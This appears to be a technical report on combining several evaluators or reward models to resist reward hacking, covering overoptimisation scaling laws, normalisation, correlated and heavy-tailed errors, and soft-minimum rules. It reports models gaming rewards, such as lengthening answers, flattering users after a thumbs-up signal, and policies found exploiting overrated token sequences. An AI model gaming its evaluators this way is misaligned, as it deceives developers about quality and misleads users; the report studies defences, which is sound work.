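# Weighted mixtures of evaluators as a defence against gaming a single measure

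## What a mixture of evaluators is, and the problem it answers

A mixture of evaluators scores each output of an AI system by a weighted average of several measures of quality. Developers can use this score to train a language model or to choose among answers the model has produced. One reason to prefer a mixture to a single measure is that a system optimized heavily for one measure tends to score well on it without having the quality it was meant to measure.

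Answer length is a simple example. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions and scored its answers with a second model that had learned to predict human preferences. During training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and the score rose. To see whether the answers had also improved, they compared the scores of old and new answers of similar length, and found that only 2% of the gain remained. They then replaced the learned score with a reward for closeness to a target length above the old average. The resulting model beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons made by a panel of language models, against 58% for the model trained on the learned score.

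Developers have since tried to remove this flaw, with mixed results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five preference-trained scorers on school mathematics and found that length affected the scores of all five. An older one favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated against that preference, favoured short answers too strongly and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Other flaws are harder to anticipate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward scored answers containing those words higher. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward never applied.

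The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Overoptimisation against one evaluator

An evaluator is anything that gives an output a score, such as a language model acting as judge, a fixed rule or an automatic metric. The target quality is what the evaluator is meant to measure, and developers can usually observe it only through costly human judgment or exact checking. A reward model is an evaluator trained on human choices. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until its scores r predict their picks. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

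e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)).

Only the difference between the two scores affects this probability, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. This causes no problem when there is only one evaluator.

The policy is the model that developers train or search to obtain high scores. Best-of-K leaves the policy itself unchanged: it draws K outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, making high-scoring outputs more probable step by step. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises

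r(y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

on average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the probability that the trained policy gives its own outputs and the probability that the starting model gives them. It is zero when the two models are identical. The constant λ sets the price of moving away.

Measuring how far optimisation can go before it does harm would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against the small models while tracking the gold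 score. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Overoptimisation is the region past the peak, where target quality falls as the measured score rises.

Two short formulas fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R(d) the gain in gold score over that policy. Then

best-of-K: R(d) = d(α − βd)

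reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets how much gold score the optimiser gains per unit of distance before the losses set in, and β determines how quickly the losses grow. For best-of-K, the divergence depends only on K and equals log K − (K − 1)/K, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 draws and about 10 for 60,000. The best-of-K curve peaks at d = α/2β, half the distance at which the whole gain is gone. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or 37% of the distance at which its gain is gone. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve cannot hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula after seeing data up to K = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to K = 60,000.

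Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the fall came later and was gentler. Despite its popularity, the drift penalty only stopped training earlier on the same curve in these runs. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. A mixture of evaluators is meant instead to raise the curve itself.

Random error in the scores cannot by itself explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score equals the target quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for higher scores then raises quality by only a fraction of the gain in score. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. Because it is positive, quality keeps rising with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's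 training data. Answer length is a possible source of such errors, since longer answers may be better within the range in the training data and worse beyond it.

Because the gold model is only a model, the experiment does not capture any difference between its labels and what people really want, a large gap that its authors acknowledge. Within that limit, the pattern has held up. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced it with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), and also found overoptimisation after flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

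More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, D), where M is the number of comparisons and D is the permitted KL divergence. Taken literally, this means that a developer limited by data must raise M to its fourth power to double the gain, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. This slow growth is one reason to look for a second evaluator with different faults.

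### The mixture criterion and the scale of the scores

Let r₁(y), …, rₙ(y) be the scores that n evaluators give to an output y. The mixture criterion is

S(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y),

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. The set of all such weightings is called the simplex. With two evaluators it is a line segment, with three a triangle, and each corner puts the whole weight on one evaluator. A reweighting rule moves the weights about within this set as new information comes in.

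Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a decomposition that makes the purpose of the formula plain. They write each score as

rᵢ(y) = q(y) + bᵢ + eᵢ(y),

with q the target quality, bᵢ an offset that is constant for a given prompt and eᵢ the error on the particular output. Because the weights sum to one, q passes into S at full strength. The offsets add the same amount to every candidate answer and cannot change which one wins. What remains is the weighted sum of the errors, and the case for mixing is that a policy finds this sum harder to exploit than the error of a single evaluator. (Errors that all the evaluators have in common pass through undiminished.)

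The decomposition assumes that all the scores are in the same units, and raw scores almost never are. Suppose a developer gives a weight of ½ each to a language-model judge, whose marks out of ten have a standard deviation of 2, and a reward model, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge scores answer A 2 points above answer B, a gap of one standard deviation. The reward model scores B 1.5 points above A, a gap of three standard deviations. The mixture of raw scores favours A by ½ × 2 − ½ × 1.5 = 0.25, but if each score is first divided by its standard deviation, the mixture favours B by 1. The effective weights, meaning the relative weights on the standardised scores, are wᵢσᵢ divided by the sum of all such products, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of evaluator i. Here they are 0.8 for the judge and 0.2 for the reward model. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the judge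 accounts for 94% of the mixture's variance, even though the two weights are equal.

Statisticians know from league tables that equal weights do not give indicators equal influence when their variances differ. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who averages three uncorrelated indicators of staff performance with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two indicators each have a variance of 1, publications account for seven ninths of the variance of the result. Rescaling every indicator to run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem, because indicators with the same range can still differ in spread. The same problem arises when language models are trained on several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) describes the usual practice as adding the rewards and then normalising the total. When rewards are combined this way in a worked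 example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one large-scale reward out of three accounts for about 91% of the variance of the sum.

The common remedy is to subtract each evaluator's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab calculate both figures from a set of outputs not used in training or search. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward within the group of answers to one prompt, before adding the rewards together. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that this has the side effect of giving more weight, for each prompt, to rewards that vary little among the answers. When the answers are about equally good, the small differences this magnifies may be mostly noise.

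Even on a fixed set of outputs, standardising is only a first approximation. A noisy evaluator's scores spread widely partly because of the noise, so dividing by that spread also shrinks the evaluator's response to real differences in quality. Replacing scores with ranks does not help either, since the gap between first and second place may be large for one evaluator and trivial for another. Afrin and Shihab conclude that where the intervals between raw scores are not meaningful, the developer must fit the conversion to a common external target, which requires at least some direct evidence about quality.

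### A hedge against error and a trade-off between goals

The same formula serves two purposes that are easy to confuse, hedging and trading off. In a hedge, all the evaluators are imperfect measures of one quality, and the weights express how far to trust each of them. In a trade-off, the evaluators measure different things that a developer wants, such as correctness and brevity, and the weights express how much of one to give up for the other. Enough human labels could show which weights in a hedge follow the target quality most closely, but labels about accuracy cannot settle how much brevity is worth in a trade-off. When two evaluators in a hedge use the same scale and give different scores, they cannot both be right. In a trade-off they can, because a correct but long-winded answer should score high on correctness and low on brevity.

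Most published work on training with several rewards concerns trade-offs between them, and some of its methods would do harm in a mixture meant as a hedge against gaming. Olaleye and colleagues study rewards such as correctness, format and length. They object that when two rewards are correlated, an ordinary weighted sum counts their shared variation twice, so their method removes the correlation before adding. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, this is equivalent to weighting the normalised scores by 2.94 and −2.01. In a mathematics experiment close to those conditions, the policy learned to do worse on the lighter-weighted reward, which fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Olaleye and colleagues report this reversal and derive the condition for it. Their objection does not apply in the same way to a hedge, because good evaluators of one quality are bound to be correlated. Much of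 the variation these evaluators share comes from the quality itself, so a method that discounts it would also discount what the mixture is meant to measure.

Deployed systems often mix the two purposes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among its reward signals whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and states that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it withdrew the update within days. User approval is partly evidence that an answer was good and partly a goal in its own right, and its proper weight depends on which of these the developer has in mind. Either way, when weights must sum to one,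 adding an evaluator with weight w multiplies every existing weight by 1 − w, including the weight of whichever evaluator was catching the fault that the new one rewards.

This report covers mixtures used as a hedge, and borrows methods from the study of trade-offs where they apply. Hedging differs from two related practices. The first is to test several evaluators and adopt the most accurate one. This gives one evaluator all the weight, so the policy can again exploit a single evaluator's errors. The accuracy test is also weak protection, because it normally uses ordinary outputs rather than the unusual ones that optimisation finds. The second practice is to keep an evaluator out of the mixture and use it only to check the results. That evaluator stays informative because outputs are not selected to score well on it, an advantage it loses if it is added to the mixture. This matters most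 when there are few evaluators, since each one added to the mixture leaves one fewer to test whether the defence works.

A faulty evaluator can still do harm in a mixture. If one member of an equal mixture of five overestimates by 5 points, the score still rises by 1 point, and Coste and colleagues point out that a plain average will not prevent a policy from exploiting a single member that overestimates. The protection depends on how large the errors can grow and on whether the other four evaluators make the same mistake.

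## Why independent errors cancel in a mixture

A mixture's protection depends on how its members' errors vary together. Afrin and Shihab split each evaluator's score into quality, offset and error. The offset bᵢ absorbs the evaluator's average error over the candidate answers to a prompt, so the remaining errors eᵢ average zero.

Suppose that n evaluators all have error variance s², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two different evaluators. With equal weights, the error of the mixture is ē = (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances that average ρs², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

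Var(ē) = (ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²) / n² = s²(1/n + (n − 1)ρ/n).

Independent errors (ρ = 0) give s²/n, so five evaluators cut the variance to a fifth. Identical errors (ρ = 1) leave it at s² however many evaluators there are. Between these extremes the variance approaches ρs² as n grows and never falls below it. The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally reliable:

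effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five evaluators whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones. Twenty are equivalent to 1.90, and adding more never brings the figure to 2. Real panels can be worse than this. Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.5 for one panel of four reward models.

### What selection does with the error

If a developer picked an answer at random, the answer's error would be zero on average. Best-of-K keeps the answer with the highest score, which may come from high quality, a positive error or both. The winner's error is therefore positive on average. Overstatement, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its quality, is the average offset b̄ plus the winner's error.

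Afrin and Shihab bound this amount by bounding the largest error among the K candidates, which the winner's error cannot exceed. They assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. Formally, the average of e^(λē) is at most e^(λ²v/2) for every λ. For normal errors v is simply Var(ē). The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all K exponentials, which gives

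average of the largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

for any positive λ. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). So

expected overstatement ≤ b̄ + √(2v log K).

Regret in this section means the gap in quality between the best of the K candidates and the one selected. The winner's quality plus its error is at least the best candidate's quality plus its error. The regret therefore cannot exceed the difference between the two errors, and

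expected regret ≤ 2√(2v log K).

The offset cancels in this comparison.

The table below gives figures for K = 32, s² = 1 and no offset. The last two columns are exact expectations for a simple case where quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the errors are also normal and independent of quality.

| Evaluators | v | √(2v log 32) | Expected overstatement | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
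| One | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Any number, ρ = 0.5 (limit) | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Five independent evaluators do better than any number of evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.5, because the square-root term for the correlated group never falls below 1.86.

The bound depends on v and log K only through their product, so a mixture with effective number m has the same bound at K^m draws as a single evaluator has at K draws. For example, the bound for one evaluator at 32 draws is the same as for five evaluators with ρ = 0.5 at about 320 draws, or for five independent evaluators at 33 million. With ρ = 0.5, adding more evaluators can never raise this number above 1,024.

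The bounds are loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K with normal errors, and found that the average overstatement reached at most 56% of its bound and the regret at most 12%. In these examples, picking one of the 32 answers at random would lose 2.07 on average, which is less than the regret bound for either one evaluator (5.27) or five independent evaluators (2.35). The bounds are more useful for showing how the risk grows with v and K than for guaranteeing that selection will help.

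With real reward models the gain was modest. Afrin and Shihab used five of them to choose among a small model's answers to 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) compared with single reward models. Overstatement fell by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The small model rarely solved a problem, so there was limited room for better selection.

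### When a mixture is worse than its best member

So far every evaluator has had the same error variance. Suppose instead that two evaluators have independent errors with variances 1 and 4. Equal weights give the mixture an error variance of ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the better evaluator alone. This happens with equal weights whenever one variance is more than three times the other. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the mixture's variance to 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, so the noisier evaluator is still worth including at a low weight.

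When errors are independent, the minimum-variance weights minimise the sum of the terms wᵢ²sᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight on evaluator i, sᵢ² is the variance of its error, and the weights sum to one. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one evaluator to another doesn't change the variance to first order, so the derivative 2wᵢsᵢ² must be the same for all of them. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/sᵢ², and the resulting variance is 1/(1/s₁² + … + 1/sₙ²).

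If the errors are correlated, let C be the matrix of their variances and covariances. The variance of the mixture's error is then wᵀCw, and the same reasoning gives weights proportional to C⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. For two evaluators with covariance c, the second weight is

w₂ = (s₁² − c) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c).

The noisier evaluator's weight is negative once c exceeds s₁². With variances of 1 and 4, this happens when the correlation passes 0.5. The formula then subtracts some of the noisier score to cancel the evaluators' shared error. A policy could raise its combined score by doing worse on the noisier evaluator, much like the reversal that Olaleye and colleagues saw in training. A mixture criterion does not allow negative weights, so the developer has to minimise wᵀCw within the simplex, which gives the noisier evaluator no weight in this example.

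A developer must know the variances and covariances of the evaluators' errors to use these weights. The variances of the scores cannot be used instead, because they include real differences in quality. Measuring the errors requires labels for the target quality, since a developer cannot detect an error that every evaluator shares from the scores alone. There are 15 variances and covariances to estimate for five evaluators, and 55 for ten. Label noise that is independent of the evaluators' errors adds the same amount to the apparent variance of every weighting, so it does not change the best weights, though it increases the number of labels needed to estimate them.

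Economists who combine forecasts have struggled with this estimation problem for decades. They call it the "forecast combination puzzle" when simple averages outperform weights that should in theory be better. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites a comparison in which the best method varied by data source, but simple averages improved accuracy the most overall. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives an explanation due to Smith and Wallis: when the best weights are close to equal, estimating them can add more error than using them removes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that estimated weights can even be further from the true optimum than equal weights are, and lists changes in the process that generates the data as another likely cause of trouble. Training a policy is such a change, because it alters the outputs that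 the evaluators score.

Estimating the weights gains little when the evaluators' error variances are similar. With independent errors of variance 1 and 1.2, the best weights are 0.545 and 0.455, and they lower the variance of the mixture only to 0.545, from 0.550 with equal weights. If the errors are normal, a developer would need about 120 outputs with exact labels before the estimated weights did as well as equal ones on average. With variances of 1 and 4, a handful of labels would be enough. It makes sense to start from equal weights and depart from them only for an evaluator that is clearly worse than the rest. In Afrin and Shihab's comparison of combination rules, no rule chose clearly better answers than the plain average, which is consistent with this approach.

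### Heavy-tailed errors

Overstatement grows slowly with K only if extreme errors are rare, which a known variance does not ensure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). It models selection as keeping only the outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality, quality has no upper limit, and the error's tail is light enough, the expected quality of the remaining outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality falls back to the average for unselected outputs, because a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary output.

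A penalty on drift from the starting model does not rule this out. Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that gives a small probability, c/t, to outputs scoring above t and otherwise behaves like the starting model. This raises the average score by about c or more. With c = 5 and t = 1,000, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.07 if the starting model exceeds a score of x with probability x⁻³, and about 2,500 if its scores follow a standard normal distribution. In the first case, which is heavy-tailed, raising t further brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero while the gain in score remains.

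Mixing does not turn heavy tails into light ones. When the sum of several independent heavy-tailed errors is large, the usual reason is a single extreme error. The average of n errors therefore exceeds a high level t roughly when one of them exceeds nt. If each exceeds x with probability x^(−a), the probability for the average is about

n × (nt)^(−a) = n^(1−a) × t^(−a).

When a = 3, an extreme overstatement is 25 times rarer with five evaluators than with one. But the largest error among K candidates still grows as the cube root of K, far faster than √(log K).

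When a is 1 or less, the errors have no finite mean and mixing backfires. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that spreading the weights more evenly over independent errors of this kind makes the mixture at least as likely to exceed any given level. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) traces special cases of the result back to 2002 and 2005. An evaluator with a fixed range of marks cannot have errors this extreme, so for most panels the result only shows where the argument for mixing would fail.

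Many distributions have tails heavier than the normal's but lighter than a power law's. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ), for which the expected largest of K errors grows as (log K)^(1/θ). Going from 32 to 1,024 draws doubles log K, so the expected largest error grows by a factor of about 1.4 for normal tails (θ = 2), 2 for exponential tails (θ = 1) and 4 for θ = ½. They conclude that best-of-K is less exposed to heavy tails than training with a KL penalty, because K limits how extreme the selected score can be.

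On ordinary text, reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a chat model with the reward model Starling 7B, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Results for random strings of tokens were less clear. A direct search for high-scoring strings found none that scored high enough for the construction above to work. These tests measured scores, not errors, although a light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error.

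The upper tail of a reward model's scores can change once a policy starts to exploit the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for token sequences that it overrates, including nonsensical ones. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. The attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A developer who checks the tails before optimisation therefore learns little about the tails afterwards.

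### Errors that depend on quality

Even light-tailed errors can make selection harmful if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works through the case in which every answer is either correct or wrong and the scores in each group are normal. Let correct answers have the higher mean score (μ_c > μ_w) and wrong answers the wider spread (σ_w > σ_c). Best-of-K helps at first, because correct answers usually score higher. As K grows, the top score increasingly comes from the group with the wider spread. The turn comes at roughly

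K* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, K* is e², or about 7 draws.

A mixture delays this turn. If the spread within each group comes entirely from evaluator error, mixing divides both standard deviations by the square root of the effective number of evaluators and leaves the difference in means unchanged. This raises K*, the number of draws at which the turn comes, to the power of the effective number. Five independent evaluators would move the turn from 7 draws to about 22,000, while five whose errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5 would move it only to 28.

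Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for harmful selection directly, testing 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. With three of those six reward models, correctness fell from the second draw onwards, and choosing the best of 32 programs instead of taking a single one lowered it by between 7.6 and 17.1 percentage points. With a fourth, correctness peaked at two draws and then fell by 5.9 points.

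Failures of this kind seem uncommon but severe, at least up to 32 draws. A larger search may still uncover them. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, quality kept rising up to 512 draws with one mildly heavy-tailed error, although their theorem implies that it eventually returns to the average.

### Search that reacts to earlier scores

The bounds above also assume that the candidates come from a fixed distribution, the one for which v describes the errors. The candidates need not be independent of one another, since the argument only involves a sum of K exponentials. But many search methods use the scores so far to decide what to try next, so their candidates don't come from a fixed distribution.

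Afrin and Shihab extend the bounds to such methods under one condition. Given everything the search has seen, the error of the next candidate must still average zero and satisfy the original inequality:

average of e^(λē) given the history ≤ e^(λ²v/2).

Averaging over all possible histories gives the same inequality as for a fixed distribution, so the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The search may use earlier scores to find better answers, as long as those scores don't reveal where the evaluators err.

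A search can easily break this condition by exploiting answer length. Suppose longer answers score higher, so a program makes each new answer a little longer than the last, and each increase adds 0.1 to the expected error without improving the answer. By the 32nd answer, the expected error is 3.1, above the 2.63 that the bound allows for one evaluator. In an equally weighted mixture of five evaluators, the expected error is 0.62 if only one rewards length, but still 3.1 if all five do.

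Reinforcement learning adapts in this way at every step, since it makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Repeated policy training can push the policy towards outputs on which the evaluators are no longer calibrated, so Afrin and Shihab exclude it from their guarantees.

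## Ways of combining the scores, from the average to the minimum

In an average, a large gain on one evaluator can outweigh losses on all the others. Suppose five evaluators with equal weights each score an output at 0. The policy finds a trick, such as a phrase that one reward model greatly overrates, which changes the five scores by +10, −1, −1, −1 and −1. The average rises by (10 − 4)/5 = 1.2, so training on the average reinforces the trick even though four of the five scores fall. The lowest score falls from 0 to −1, so training on the minimum discourages the trick.

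Other rules fall between the average and the minimum, and limit how far one high score can make up for several low ones. They all depend on differences between the evaluators' scores, so, like the average, they cannot correct an error that all the evaluators share.

### The soft minimum

One rule between the two is the soft minimum,

M = −(1/b) log(w₁e^(−br₁) + … + wₙe^(−brₙ)),

where the positive constant b sets how strongly low scores count. The trick changes M by +0.43 when b = 0.1 and by −0.78 when b = 1. It stops paying at about b = 0.19.

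For small b, e^(−br) is close to 1 − br + b²r²/2. Substituting this into the formula and expanding the logarithm to the same order gives

M ≈ r̄ − (b/2)V,

where r̄ is the weighted average of the scores and V is their weighted variance across the evaluators. As b shrinks to zero, M becomes the average. For large b, let m be the lowest score and let w be the total weight of the evaluators that give it. The sum inside the logarithm is then at least we^(−bm) and at most e^(−bm), so

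m ≤ M ≤ m + (1/b) log(1/w).

As b grows, the upper limit on M approaches the minimum score, m, so M does too. In the example, four evaluators with a total weight of 0.8 give the lowest score, so M is within 0.22 of the minimum at b = 1.

The gradient shows how the rule works between these limits. If evaluator i's score rises slightly, M rises by that amount times

pᵢ = wᵢe^(−brᵢ) / (w₁e^(−br₁) + … + wₙe^(−brₙ)).

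These numbers are never negative and sum to one. So for small changes, the soft minimum is a mixture criterion whose weights depend on the output and shift towards the evaluator with the lowest score. When the scores are equal, all five weights are 0.2. After the trick, the evaluator that overrates the phrase has a weight of 0.077 at b = 0.1 and about four in a million at b = 1. Each of the others has a weight of 0.231 at b = 0.1.

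Because the weights start out equal, the soft minimum does not completely rule out the trick. Suppose the policy can apply a fraction t of it, raising the first evaluator's score by 10t and lowering each of the other four by t. For very small t, M rises as fast as the average, whatever the value of b. It stops rising when the first evaluator's weight falls to 1/11, because ten times that weight then equals the combined weight of the other four. This happens at t = 0.083/b. At b = 1, the policy therefore does best by applying about 8% of the trick, which raises M by 0.04. The true minimum falls as soon as the policy applies any of the trick.

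The soft minimum also has an interpretation as a contest. It equals the smallest value of

p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ + (1/b) KL(p ‖ w)

over all weightings p in the simplex. An opponent picks the weights that make the output look worst, and pays a charge for moving away from the developer's weights w. As b grows the charge disappears, and the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score.

### The argument over averaging candidate goals

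AI safety researchers debated the weakness of averages in more abstract terms in 2019. They took the scores from candidate utility functions, each a possible formal statement of what people want, and weighted each candidate by the probability that it is right. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) that a system which properly accounts for all this uncertainty no longer has a Goodhart problem.

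Averaging over what people might value can make a robot careful about things that nobody listed. In Armstrong's example, a robot crossing a grid loses 1 point per turn and 100 points for running over a baby. With only these penalties, it crushes vases that people also value. Suppose it instead learns that people value about one type of object in six, at 10 points each. Its best route then takes nine turns and runs over two objects of unknown value, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. If it learns that people value one type in three, its best route runs over only one.

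Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, replied that a weighted average of imperfect utility functions is just another imperfect utility function. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but the difference is only one of degree. Demski called the incentive to hedge "fairly weak", because the optimiser will still accept a terrible result on one candidate utility function for moderate gains on many others. A candidate's weight sets the rate at which the optimiser trades it against the rest, but does not guarantee it any share of the outcome.

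In a first analysis, Demski found that the winning outcome is sure to have some value under the true utility only if that utility has a weight above one half. If every utility is scaled from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w, the outcome that is best for the true utility scores at least w. An outcome that is worthless under the true utility can score up to 1 − w, if every other candidate utility rates it 1, so it can win when w is below one half. When w is above one half, the true utility u of the winning outcome must satisfy wu + (1 − w) ≥ w, so u is at least (2w − 1)/w. With w = 0.6, this guarantees only a third of the maximum.

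In a panel of five equally weighted evaluators, each has a weight of 0.2. Limiting every score to between 0 and 1 would stop the +10 trick, since one evaluator could then add at most 0.2 to the average. But four evaluators that make the same mistake could still outweigh the one that is right.

Demski acknowledged that this worst case is too pessimistic. Candidates get high weights by fitting the same evidence about human preferences, so they should agree with the true utility on many outcomes. The same is true of good evaluators of one quality, at least on ordinary outputs. But candidates that fit the evidence equally well can differ widely on the unusual outputs that heavy optimisation finds. Demski also questioned whether the list of candidates would contain a true utility.

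In the comments on Demski's post, Armstrong objected that the one-half threshold assumes the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing one key ingredient of value sharply reduces utility, the optimiser has a strong reason to preserve it. Armstrong suggested that human values may look like a smooth minimum over several features, in which case the best approximation is a smooth minimum over all the plausible features, with different weights. This defends averaging by building the soft minimum into the candidates. Demski agreed that the argument needs some further assumption, but was unsure it should be about resources.

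Another commenter argued that a mixture can greatly reduce failures that occur because a measure is only correlated with the goal, provided enough of the weight rests on measures that cause the goal and are hard to game. Demski answered with the example of a system that is equally unsure whether to make paperclips or staples. If an object that counts as both takes more than twice the material, the system gets a higher average by making only one of the two. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a player does not know which arm of a slot machine pays and never sees the results. The player maximises expected value by always pulling the arm most likely to pay.

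Averaging is the right rule if the probabilities are right and the candidates cover what matters, but developers can't expect either from a handful of reward models.

### What the minimum costs

The minimum avoids the compensation problem but has several problems of its own. The first is that it depends on each score's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding a constant offset to one evaluator's scores can change which answer has the highest minimum, though not which has the highest average. If one evaluator's scores for a prompt run 5 points below the others', that evaluator supplies the minimum for almost every answer, and the policy is in effect optimised against it alone. Subtracting each evaluator's overall mean may not fix this, because an evaluator's offset can differ from prompt to prompt, as Afrin and Shihab note.

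The minimum is also noisier than the average when errors are well behaved. Suppose that five evaluators have independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1. The average of the five errors has a variance of 0.2, and the lowest of them has a variance of 0.45. By this measure, the minimum of five evaluators is only as reliable as the average of 2.2. (The lowest error is also negative on average, but by the same amount for every answer, so this doesn't affect the choice.)

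Heavy-tailed errors reverse the comparison. If each independent error exceeds a high level t with probability t⁻³, the average of five exceeds t with probability about t⁻³/25. The minimum exceeds t only when all five errors do, which has probability t⁻¹⁵. At t = 10, the probabilities are 4 in 100,000 for the average and 1 in a million billion for the minimum. But the minimum underrates good answers more often, since any one of the five evaluators can cause a large underestimate. In best-of-K this may do little harm if there are other good answers to choose from.

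It does more harm when the same evaluator is wrong about a whole class of good answers. Suppose four sound evaluators are used with a reward model that favours short answers too strongly, like some that Fein and colleagues tested. A longer, better answer raises each sound score by 2 and lowers the faulty one by 3. The table compares this case with the trick, with equal weights and all scores starting at zero.

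| Rule | Trick: +10, −1, −1, −1, −1 | Better answer: −3, +2, +2, +2, +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +1.20 | +1.00 |
| Soft minimum, b = 0.1 | +0.43 | +0.78 |
| Soft minimum, b = 0.3 | −0.29 | +0.24 |
| Soft minimum, b = 1 | −0.78 | −1.42 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | −3.00 |

The average accepts both changes and the minimum rejects both. A soft minimum with b between about 0.19 and 0.38 rejects the trick and accepts the better answer. That range depends on the sizes of the errors, so a developer who does not know them in advance would have to tune b on outputs of known quality.

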